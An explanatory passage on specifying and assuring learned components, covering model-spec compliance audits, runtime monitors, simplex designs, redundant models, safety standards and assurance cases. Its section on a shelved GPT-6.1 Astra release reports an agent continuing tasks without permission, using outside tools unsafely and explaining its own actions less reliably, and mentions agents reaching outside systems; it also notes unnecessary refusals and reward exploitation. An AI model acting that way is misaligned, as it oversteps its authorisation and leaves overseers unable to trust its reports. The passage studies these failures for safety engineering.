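Most of what people ask a general-purpose model to do has no predefined correct answer, unlike a database task, which has a correct final state. Developers instead describe the behaviour they want in long documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company updates often, ranges from firm constraints, such as avoiding extremist content, to traits such as empathy. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution" of principles. These documents are the closest thing the models have to a specification, so testers can test how well each model follows the document written for it.

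*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One language model wrote prompts to test each statement in a specification, the model under test answered them, and another language model judged whether the answers complied. The audit used 2,360 prompts. Anthropic's models did best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% compliance with Anthropic's constitution.

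Even the best performer in 2025 therefore fell well short of full compliance with its developer's document. The 84% figure doesn't measure the rate a user would have seen, because a model wrote the prompts to probe each statement, not to match the operational profile, and the judge could misread a vague statement just as the tested model could. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

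Language-model agents fail to do what is specified partly because the specifications are flawed. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to put one value ahead of another. In a hypothetical case, a user asks for a frank opinion of a hopeless business plan, and the specification calls for both honesty and encouragement but may not rank them. The researchers compared how 12 leading models responded to their scenarios. Where the models disagreed most, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to separate a good answer from a mediocre one.

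Disagreement among models is a useful warning sign because it is easy to measure. If several capable models act differently when given the same rule, the rule probably needs rewriting. Agreement is weaker evidence that a rule is sound, because models trained on similar data may misinterpret it in the same way, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

When a specification leaves a conflict open, training still has to reward one answer over another. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the people who rate answers and the training algorithm then settle the conflict. The model learns a rule that nobody wrote down, so a developer that changes its raters or its training method could change the model's behaviour without editing the specification. The paper also notes that the stress tests found unnecessary refusals, and that these problems appeared even among models trained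 on the same specification.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest combining ordinary language with a few hard limits, such as "accomplish the user's goal but never delete files outside the working directory". Ordinary software can enforce such a limit whatever the model tries to do. For other behavior, they propose requirements on the distribution of results, such as success on at least 95% of runs. A tester could support that claim for a single task with 59 runs and no failures. A company could set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to real customers.

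### A release stopped over scope

After internal tests, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't keep to its limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company announced the decision on 28 September 2026. It had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

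Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. These problems are worse together, because someone who delegates a long task may have only the agent's own account to rely on.

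The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying in scope. The two conflict because a missing permission is another obstacle to finishing the task, and training that rewards getting past obstacles may not teach the model which ones to respect.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better at complex tasks but worse at keeping to its instructions, which is evidence against assuming that more capable models will be more reliable. The press accounts give no failure rate or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how much worse it was. Nor can they tell whether it narrowly missed a fixed standard or OpenAI made a judgement under pressure. The company was already under scrutiny because its agents had reached outside systems during training and testing. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses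 GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI said the model in the latest of those incidents, on 20 September, was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, and that this work could contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

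## Keeping a system within its requirements when the learned component fails

A system can meet its requirements even if it includes an agent that sometimes exceeds its permissions or a detector that sometimes misses a child. These requirements apply to the whole system, so engineers can accept a weaker learned component if another part stops its mistakes from causing harm. For example, a company might let an agent propose refunds while ordinary software blocks any above $100.

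That other part is often a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that watches the component and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong.

### What a monitor adds to the braking system

The car in the earlier braking example may miss at most one pedestrian encounter in a million. Suppose its detector misses a share *d* of encounters, and a monitor catches a share *c* of those misses in time for the car to stop. (All the figures for this car are illustrative.) The system then misses:

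*d* × (1 − *c*)

If the monitor catches 99% of misses, the detector can miss one encounter in 10,000 and the system will still miss only one in a million (10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶). The detector's target is 100 times less strict than without the monitor, and about 30,000 failure-free encounters are enough to support it.

The developers must also show that the monitor catches 99% of misses. By the failure-free rule, they need to observe 299 misses, all caught by the monitor, to have 95% confidence. But a detector that misses one encounter in 10,000 needs about 3 million encounters to produce that many misses, which is as much driving as the developers would have needed without a monitor.

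Engineers can save time with fault injection, making the detector fail on purpose, for instance by deleting a pedestrian from its output, and checking whether the car still stops. They can inject 299 misses in a day, but the result is valid only if the injected misses resemble real ones. Suppose the monitor catches 99.9% of misses in ordinary conditions but only half of those in thick fog, and a tenth of real misses happen in fog. Fault injection on clear days would show that the monitor catches 99.9% of misses, but it would catch only 94.9% of real ones, and the system would miss five times as many pedestrians as it is allowed to.

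The developers can also choose a monitor simple enough to prove correct by analysis, such as a short program that brakes whenever the radar reports an object within stopping distance. They still need evidence that the radar reports people reliably, but they can collect it from any encounter with a person, without waiting for the detector to miss someone.

### Checking outputs and inputs

The simplest monitors check whether the component's output is possible. They use the latest output, usually with a few earlier ones, and trigger when a value is out of range or changes too fast. For example, a pedestrian detected 40 metres away in one frame and 5 metres away a tenth of a second later would have to be moving at 350 metres per second. The system can then discard the reading, and brake if the bad readings continue.

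Output checks work best when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A simple program can confirm that a sorted list is complete and in order, however complicated the program that sorted it, and if the check fails, the system can use a slower sorting program that engineers have proved correct. Pedestrian detection has no equivalent check, because an empty road is a plausible output even when the detector has missed someone. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, notes that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its perception without checking it. A monitor that checks whether the planned path is clear can't catch a missed pedestrian if it relies on the same detector that missed them.

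Other monitors check for unfamiliar inputs. Developers might record the network's typical internal activity on its training images. In use, the monitor scores how far the activity produced by each new image departs from that pattern, and the car slows down or stops if the score exceeds a threshold.

However, the network can get familiar images wrong and unfamiliar ones right. The detector that Bennaceur and colleagues tested missed children in clear weather, and this kind of monitor might well have passed those images as normal. The monitor might also stop the car for a carnival float that the detector handles correctly. Lowering the monitor's threshold catches more failures but causes more unnecessary stops.

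### The simplex pattern

The best-known design, the simplex architecture, pairs a complicated controller with a simple one. Lui Sha described it in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as switching between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one, so that the system has the features of the first and keeps the safety of the second.

In a version for learned components, the learned controller proposes an action, and a decision module uses the vehicle's current state to calculate which states it could reach next. If the simple controller couldn't recover from one of those states, the module gives control to the simple controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't need to do the same job as the learned one. For example, a car's backup controller has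 to stop the car safely but doesn't have to navigate to the destination.

The switch has to happen early enough for the car to stop before it reaches the pedestrian. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and it then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It needs 16.6 metres to stop, so the decision module must act while the pedestrian is at least that far away. If it acts half a second after that point, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

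Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) made an early case for using this pattern with learned components in aircraft. Engineers can't trace anything in a neural network's code back to a requirement, so they can't rule out unintended behaviour. With a monitor and a safe alternative in place, the network may still behave in unintended ways, but this shouldn't affect safety. The argument is sound as long as the monitor has accurate information and a safe alternative exists. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, also covers protecting AI-controlled equipment by conventional means.

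### A flight test and a simulation

Aircraft can't simply stop, so their fallbacks have to keep them flying. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that they tested in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Its backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. From the aircraft's current state, the monitor predicted what would happen if the aircraft began the turn immediately, and calculated the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It then blended the pilot's command with the backup command:

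command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over. The constant β sets how close to the limit the monitor starts to intervene. Unlike the original simplex design, which switches abruptly, this one lets the pilot keep partial control near the limit.

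In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points over five flights, although the aircraft briefly exceeded its g-force limits by a fraction of a g because it responded to commands slightly late.

Even if the tests were a random sample of flight conditions, 14 passes would support only the claim that the monitor fails less than 19% of the time. Confidence in the monitor has to come mainly from the mathematics, which guarantees safety for a simplified model of the aircraft with no wind. In addition, the monitor supervised a human pilot in these tests, not a learned controller.

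Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested a learned controller, though only in simulation. About 65 delivery drones shared crossing and merging routes. Every second, the controller commanded each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up, to keep the drones at least 100 metres apart. The researchers then corrupted the satellite navigation data with position errors of up to 60 metres, chosen to make dangerous encounters look safe.

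The study compared two monitors, both of which calculated the most dangerous positions consistent with the bad data. One overrode the controller's commands whenever they broke a hand-written safety rule, and it barely improved safety. The other passed the worst-case positions to the controller without overriding its commands, which reduced near mid-air collisions (passes within 100 metres) by 90%.

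Zongo and Wei conclude that correcting a learned controller's inputs can work better than overriding its decisions. This is a useful warning about hand-written rules, but it isn't strong evidence against the simplex pattern, because the overriding monitor had no verified fallback. When none of the three commands satisfied the rule, the monitor picked the one that broke it least. Correcting the inputs doesn't guarantee safety either, because the learned controller must still respond well to them.

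### Redundant models and shared errors

Engineers can also run several models on the same input and compare their answers. If the models disagree, the system follows the majority or goes into a safe state. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs and disconnected if the programs' outputs stayed too far apart, because the crew had backup procedures for landing. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed.

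Comparing two programs' outputs doesn't help when both make the same mistake. Identical copies always make the same mistakes, and *GURU* (2026) notes that such shared faults are the main concern about simultaneous failures in digital control systems for nuclear plants. Separately written programs also share some mistakes.

The classic evidence is the 27-version experiment mentioned earlier, which Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote programs to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the main experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later gave the same specification to AI coding agents for *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

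| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main experiment | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Test inputs | 1 million | 1 million |
| Inputs on which two or more programs should fail, if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

Some of the shared mistakes came from difficult geometry. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line not only when the angle between them is zero, but also when it is 180 degrees. Many of the AI agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the programming language did not remove these shared mistakes.

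Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider voting worthwhile. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in the million tests, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed an average of 131 times. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Discarding that program would have lowered the single-program average to about 173, so most of the benefit of voting came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

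Voting also produced modest gains in a broader experiment. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without an error from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain they would have expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when the same model wrote all the programs.

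Language models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more among the more accurate models, even those from different companies, so developers can't assume that better models will make better backups for each other.

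Voting among models can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which model was right.

For the braking system, two detectors that each miss one encounter in 1,000 would jointly miss one in a million if their misses were independent. If the second detector misses even 1% of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the joint rate is one in 100,000, or ten times the allowance. As with any other monitor, developers therefore need evidence of how the second detector performs on the first one's failures. A second detector is more likely to help if it works differently from the first, so *Synergistic Simplex*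 (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor. Dark clothing doesn't impair radar detection, for instance, although the software that combines radar and camera data can still discard a correct detection.

### Handing over to a person

Many designs rely on a person as the last fallback. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan for a neural network that flies one aircraft into formation with another. A monitor prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area, and a safety pilot on board can take control at any time. But test pilots are trained to expect trouble, unlike most people who use automated systems.

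Drivers may also be too slow. Suppose a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 50 km/h the car covers 69 metres in that time, about four times the distance it needs to stop by itself. A handover therefore can't protect a pedestrian who steps into the road. It can work when conditions worsen gradually, as when fog builds up, provided the car alerts the driver early and can stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond.

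People also stop paying attention to systems that rarely fail. The operator in the Tempe crash was streaming a television show. If a car encounters one pedestrian every ten hours, a detector that misses one in 10,000 fails once in 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time driving. A driver could never see a failure in a whole career and would have little reason to keep watching. Improving the detector can therefore make the driver a worse fallback.

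If an inattentive driver catches only half of the detector's misses, the detector can miss at most two encounters in a million if the system is to meet its target, so the driver adds almost nothing to the reliability argument. Agents that ask for approval before acting may have the same problem, because someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may approve a harmful one without reading it.

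### False alarms and unsafe fallbacks

A monitor has far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to catch a real failure. If the car's monitor makes ten checks a second and wrongly triggers on one in a million, the car will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. The detector misses a pedestrian once every 100,000 hours, so the car makes about 3,600 unnecessary stops for each pedestrian the monitor might save.

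Developers can reduce unnecessary braking by requiring several alarms in a row before the car brakes, but waiting for two more checks adds 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels nearly 3 metres. Uber's engineers added a one-second delay for much the same reason. A better remedy is to let the safe and learned controllers share information. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends some information to the learned controller so that the learned controller triggers fewer unnecessary fallbacks.

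The fallback can be dangerous too. Turning a signal red is safe because a train can wait, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than before. Even a safe fallback may prevent the car from finishing its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most safety filters for cars check for collisions and safe manoeuvres, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its task.

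Where no safe fallback exists, a monitor can detect a failure but can't prevent the harm, so the learned component has to meet the whole requirement alone. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by restricting how the system operates. At 20 km/h, the car in the example needs only 3.3 metres to stop instead of 16.6. If it slows down whenever visibility is poor, a short-range sensor may be enough to protect the pedestrians its detector misses.

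## How safety standards grade software, and their extension to learned components

A car's brakes can kill someone if they fail and its seat heater probably can't, so it makes sense to develop the brakes more carefully. Safety standards formalise this with integrity levels, which engineers assign to each safety function according to the harm its failure could cause. The level determines which development methods they must use. Aviation has its own set of levels. Committees designed these schemes for hardware and hand-written programs, and are now extending them to learned components.

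### From a hazard to a level

ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, has four levels, from A (the least demanding) to D (the most demanding). Engineers start by listing hazards, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and rate each one on three criteria.

| Rating | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: injuries people may not survive |
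| Exposure | E1: the situation hardly ever arises | E4: it arises on almost every drive |
| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% could |

The standard has a table that gives the level for each combination, but adding the three numbers produces the same result. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

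The car in the earlier braking example meets a crossing pedestrian every ten hours. The ratings here are illustrative. Hitting someone could kill them, so severity is S3. An owner who drives an hour a day meets about three crossing pedestrians a month, so exposure is E3. If nobody is watching the road, nobody can step in, so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 9, so the function gets level C. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, controllability would be C2 and level B would be enough.

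A function is difficult to grade when the driver is present but not watching. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) warn in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that drivers may overestimate an assistance system and stop monitoring it, and that automation can erode the skills they need to intervene. A team that justified level B by assuming such a driver would intervene would have graded the function too low, even if every part worked as designed.

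Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its path". The goal takes the hazard's level, and so does every requirement they derive from it, down to the software. At each stage of development, the standard lists methods and how strongly it recommends them at each level. Salay and colleagues give the list for handling software errors as an example:

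| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Graceful degradation (continuing with reduced service) | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Independent parallel redundancy | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Error-correcting codes for data | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

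Moving up one level, from C to D, can therefore mean building a second, independent channel, which is expensive.

### Failure rates in IEC 61508

ISO 26262 is the automotive version of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and attaches a failure rate to each. For functions that act once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, the rate is the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, such as brakes, it is the probability of dangerous failure per hour.

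IEC (1997) set out the bands below in a draft of the first edition. The testing columns apply the failure-free rule to the upper end of each band, at 95% confidence.

| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
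| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

Suppose the pressure in a reactor becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the owner will accept an explosion at most once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, so it needs SIL 3. IEC 61508 offers several methods of choosing a level as examples, and doesn't require this one.

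Testing can support even SIL 4 for a function that acts rarely, if the tests represent real emergencies. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 2 already takes 3 million hours of testing, which is more than 340 years with a single copy. The braking function's target of 10⁻⁷ per hour is at the strict end of SIL 2.

Engineers can't claim a failure rate below the SIL 4 band for any single system, although they may claim a lower rate for several sufficiently independent systems together. IEC also requires that any parts shared between functions meet the highest level among those functions, unless engineers can show that the functions are independent enough. This rule is awkward for neural networks. If one network detects pedestrians for the brakes and also draws them on the dashboard display, its developers can't easily separate the two jobs, so the whole network must meet the level required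 for the brakes.

### What a level means for software

Engineers can estimate a circuit's failure rate from data on its parts. Software has only systematic faults, and IEC accepts that engineers have to rely on "qualitative techniques and judgements" for these. The second edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that the probability of systematic failures generally can't be quantified, but it lets developers claim that a function achieves its target failure rate if they have met all the standard's requirements. A program rated at safety integrity level (SIL) 3 is therefore one developed with the rigour prescribed for that level, and its failure rate may never have been measured.

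Salay and Czarnecki identify the same principle in ISO 26262, which concentrates on developers working with enough rigour to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level rather than on measuring the error rate.

The main criticism is that little evidence links rigour to failure rate. IEC bases its requirements for systematic faults on practical experience in industry. That experience can show that reviews catch mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that SIL 3 methods produce programs ten times as reliable as SIL 2 methods. Even an unbroken run of successes leaves some doubt about the next product, as Littlewood and Strigini point out.

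Manufacturers of mass-produced goods could check after release whether software developed to a given safety integrity level (SIL) achieves the failure rate that level requires. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 30 million hours in a month, which is enough to test a SIL 3 claim if someone reliably identifies the accidents caused by the software. Learned components pose a further problem because most of the experience behind the standards comes from hand-written programs.

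### Which methods fail to transfer

Salay and colleagues checked which of the 75 software techniques in ISO 26262 would work on a learned component. They assumed programmers would still write the overall architecture, and concentrated on the 34 techniques for individual units of software. About 40% of those didn't apply at all.

Most of the techniques that transfer directly to learned components treat the component as a black box. One example is testing values at the edges of the permitted range. Fault injection also transfers directly, since engineers can break connections in a neural network or change its weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as walk-throughs, in which reviewers go through the code step by step. The rest, such as a ban on using the same variable name for several purposes, make sense only for code.

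Many highly recommended techniques transferred directly to learned components, but most of them were for the lower levels. Developers therefore have fewer techniques they can use unchanged at the higher levels, where failures would do the most harm.

Salay and Czarnecki's later study counts 83 methods, apparently because it adds eight coding guidelines. Its weighted scores cover an implementation people can't understand as well as the missing specification discussed earlier:

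| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people can't understand the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Both problems apply to a pedestrian detector. Salay and Czarnecki didn't score that combination, but such a network's scores can't exceed 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

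These percentages probably overstate the practical loss, because some methods matter less than others. The rule on variable names exists to help people spot mistakes, and there may be other ways to do that. Salay and colleagues therefore suggest that the standard require methods by purpose, such as "accepted clarity increasing" techniques, instead of by name. Developers of learned components could then comply, but an assessor would have to judge whether a technique served its purpose, which is harder than checking that somebody used it.

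They also advise against encouraging end-to-end designs, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. ISO 26262 depends on dividing a system into stable parts that engineers can examine separately. Even if researchers could identify such parts inside a trained network, retraining it on slightly different data could rearrange them.

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as in the Tempe crash.

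Under ISO 21448, engineers look for limitations in the sensors and algorithms, and for foreseeable misuse by drivers. They then search for situations in which a limitation could cause an accident, such as low sun shining into a camera. The standard classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and developers try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. The main difficulty is finding the unknown hazardous situations. Salay and Czarnecki, who reviewed the standard while it was in development, noted that it addressed limitations at the level of the whole vehicle and had no detailed requirements for developing software.

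ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover their limitations. It also covers uses of AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. The document deals with datasets, testing, monitoring on the road, and re-approval after retraining, but leaves the original hazard analysis to the older standards.

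ISO decided against detailed requirements for the AI itself, reasoning that its uses vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. Each project team must instead make its own case that the AI in its vehicle is safe enough. This is a big change from a list of methods for each level, because developers must now explain why the methods they chose are sufficient.

### AI in safety functions outside cars

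ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI in safety functions generally, including those in machinery. Mature safety standards didn't deal with AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. The report separates three relations between AI and safety functions:

- AI performs the safety function. For example, a camera system stops a press when it detects a hand.
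- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls. For example, a light barrier cuts the power to a learning robot arm when someone comes close. Many runtime monitors belong here.
- Engineers use AI to develop a safety function. For example, a language model writes test cases for an ordinary program.

It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, which can include a transparent model based on a well-understood physical relationship. Engineers can't fully meet those standards for Class II, but they can find additional methods to close the gap. For Class III, no known methods close it. New research could therefore move a pedestrian detector from Class III to Class II without any change to the network. The report combines the class with a "usage level", which reflects how much the AI can affect safety, to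 give a rough indication of risk.

TR 5469 is informative, so nobody has to follow it. ISO and IEC are developing it into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, through a joint working group of experts in AI and functional safety. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, part 1 will contain requirements to use alongside existing safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC registered the first two parts as projects in May 2024. The voting and comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and a draft at that stage can still change.

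### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

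The braking system with a monitor fits this form. The claim is that the system misses at most one encounter in a million. The argument combines the detector's miss rate with the share of misses the monitor catches, and the evidence is the test results for each. With the case written out this way, a reviewer can see which parts to question and might, for instance, ask for evidence that the injected misses resemble real ones.

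Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such a case for a learned component. It has six stages, and at the end of each the team fills in a standard argument pattern with its evidence. The examples about pedestrians below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the team does | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
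| 1. Safety scoping | Describes the system and its surroundings, and gives the component its share of the safety requirements | Miss at most one encounter in 10,000 |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates these into requirements on the model | Set limits on misses and false alarms, separately for adults and children |
| 3. Data management | Specifies the data, justifies the choice, and collects sets for training, internal testing and verification | Use the car's own type of camera, and include dusk and rain |
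| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models, records design decisions and picks the best | Compare networks on the internal test set |
| 5. Model verification | Checks the chosen model against its requirements | Test it on encounters the developers haven't seen |
| 6. Model deployment | Puts the model into the system, tests realistic scenarios and logs errors | Check that the car stops in time after a detection |

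In stage 3, the team specifies how relevant, accurate, balanced and complete the data must be. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an accuracy requirement for a skin cancer classifier. At least three experts check each image and label it cancerous if they are in doubt. This makes the labels more cautious but leads to more false alarms.

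If the model fails at any stage, the team returns to an earlier one. Settling the requirements before training can save a lot of wasted work. But the method relies on the wider safety process to set the right requirements, so it can't correct a misunderstanding of the component's purpose.

### What changes for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error. It takes actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. AMLAS-RL, by Imrie and colleagues, adapts AMLAS for this kind of training. It keeps the six stages, but the team has to judge sequences of actions, because a single action, such as a turn of the steering wheel, is rarely safe or unsafe by itself.

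The biggest change is in stage 3. There is no fixed dataset to collect, so the team instead writes plans for training and internal testing, while an independent team writes a verification plan and keeps it from the developers. In stage 4, the developers also record the reward function, the formula that calculates the reward, because software can earn a high reward in ways nobody wanted. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that avoids penalties for driving too close to others by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors. In stage 6, the error log includes the steps that led to each failure.

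Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, stay out of unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' tests | Independent tests, random starts | Independent tests, starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
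| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests, but the independent team found that it missed two of the requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. This illustrates why the verification plan should be secret, since developers who knew about the difficult starts could have trained for them.

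However, some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a test of 1,000 missions like the developers', a vehicle with a true success rate of only 58% would score 60.2% or better about one time in 12. The average time in unsafe zones also can't show that the vehicle met the limit, because an average of 15 steps could mean 30 steps in half the missions and none in the rest. Only the collision result meets its requirement by a comfortable margin.

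The independent team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and checked it with formal methods. The published formulas appear to swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. This is probably an error in the write-up, because the reported results make sense only when the codes are swapped back, but a real safety case could contain the same kind of mistake.

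### Fixed rules or assurance cases

The best argument for fixed rules is that an outsider can check whether a team followed them. An assessor can check whether a level D project used independent redundancy, however persuasively the company argues its case. Rules also pass on lessons from past accidents to teams that might not have thought of them. But a team can follow every rule and still build an unsafe product, particularly if the rules were written for a different technology.

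The two approaches overlap, since ISO 26262 also requires a safety case. As Salay and Czarnecki describe it, that case shows that the team followed the prescribed steps with enough rigour and traces the software back to the hazards. The team can largely assume that the prescribed steps are the right ones, whereas under ISO/PAS 8800 it also has to argue that the steps are right.

Supporters of assurance cases can reply that nobody has enough experience with learned components to write a complete set of rules. Lee and colleagues give several reasons why traditional methods are a poor fit for modern AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Testers often have no agreed right answer, so they compare the model with an existing, uncertified system. Suppliers may update models without notice.

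Unannounced updates also undermine assurance cases. Lee and colleagues propose updating the case continuously from test and monitoring results, having outside bodies validate each version, and storing it in a registry. This would help, but somebody still has to decide when a change is large enough to invalidate the old evidence.

The most serious criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias. A team arguing that its system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and may explain away contrary evidence. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft, one of which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed dangers it should have identified. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years,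 and had treated the case as paperwork.

Independent checking reduces this bias. In the York demonstration, the outside team found a weakness because its job was to look for failures. Regulators could also require developers to present the strongest argument they can find that the system is unsafe. Fixed rules are also open to this bias, because a completed checklist can be as reassuring as a well-written case.

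Following established rules is sensible for the conventional software around a learned component, since most of the rules were written for such software. An assurance case is hard to avoid for the component itself, because about 40% of the methods don't apply to it and have no agreed replacements. A regulator that accepts assurance cases needs staff with the expertise and time to find flaws in them, which costs more than checking a list.

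## Certifying machine learning in aviation

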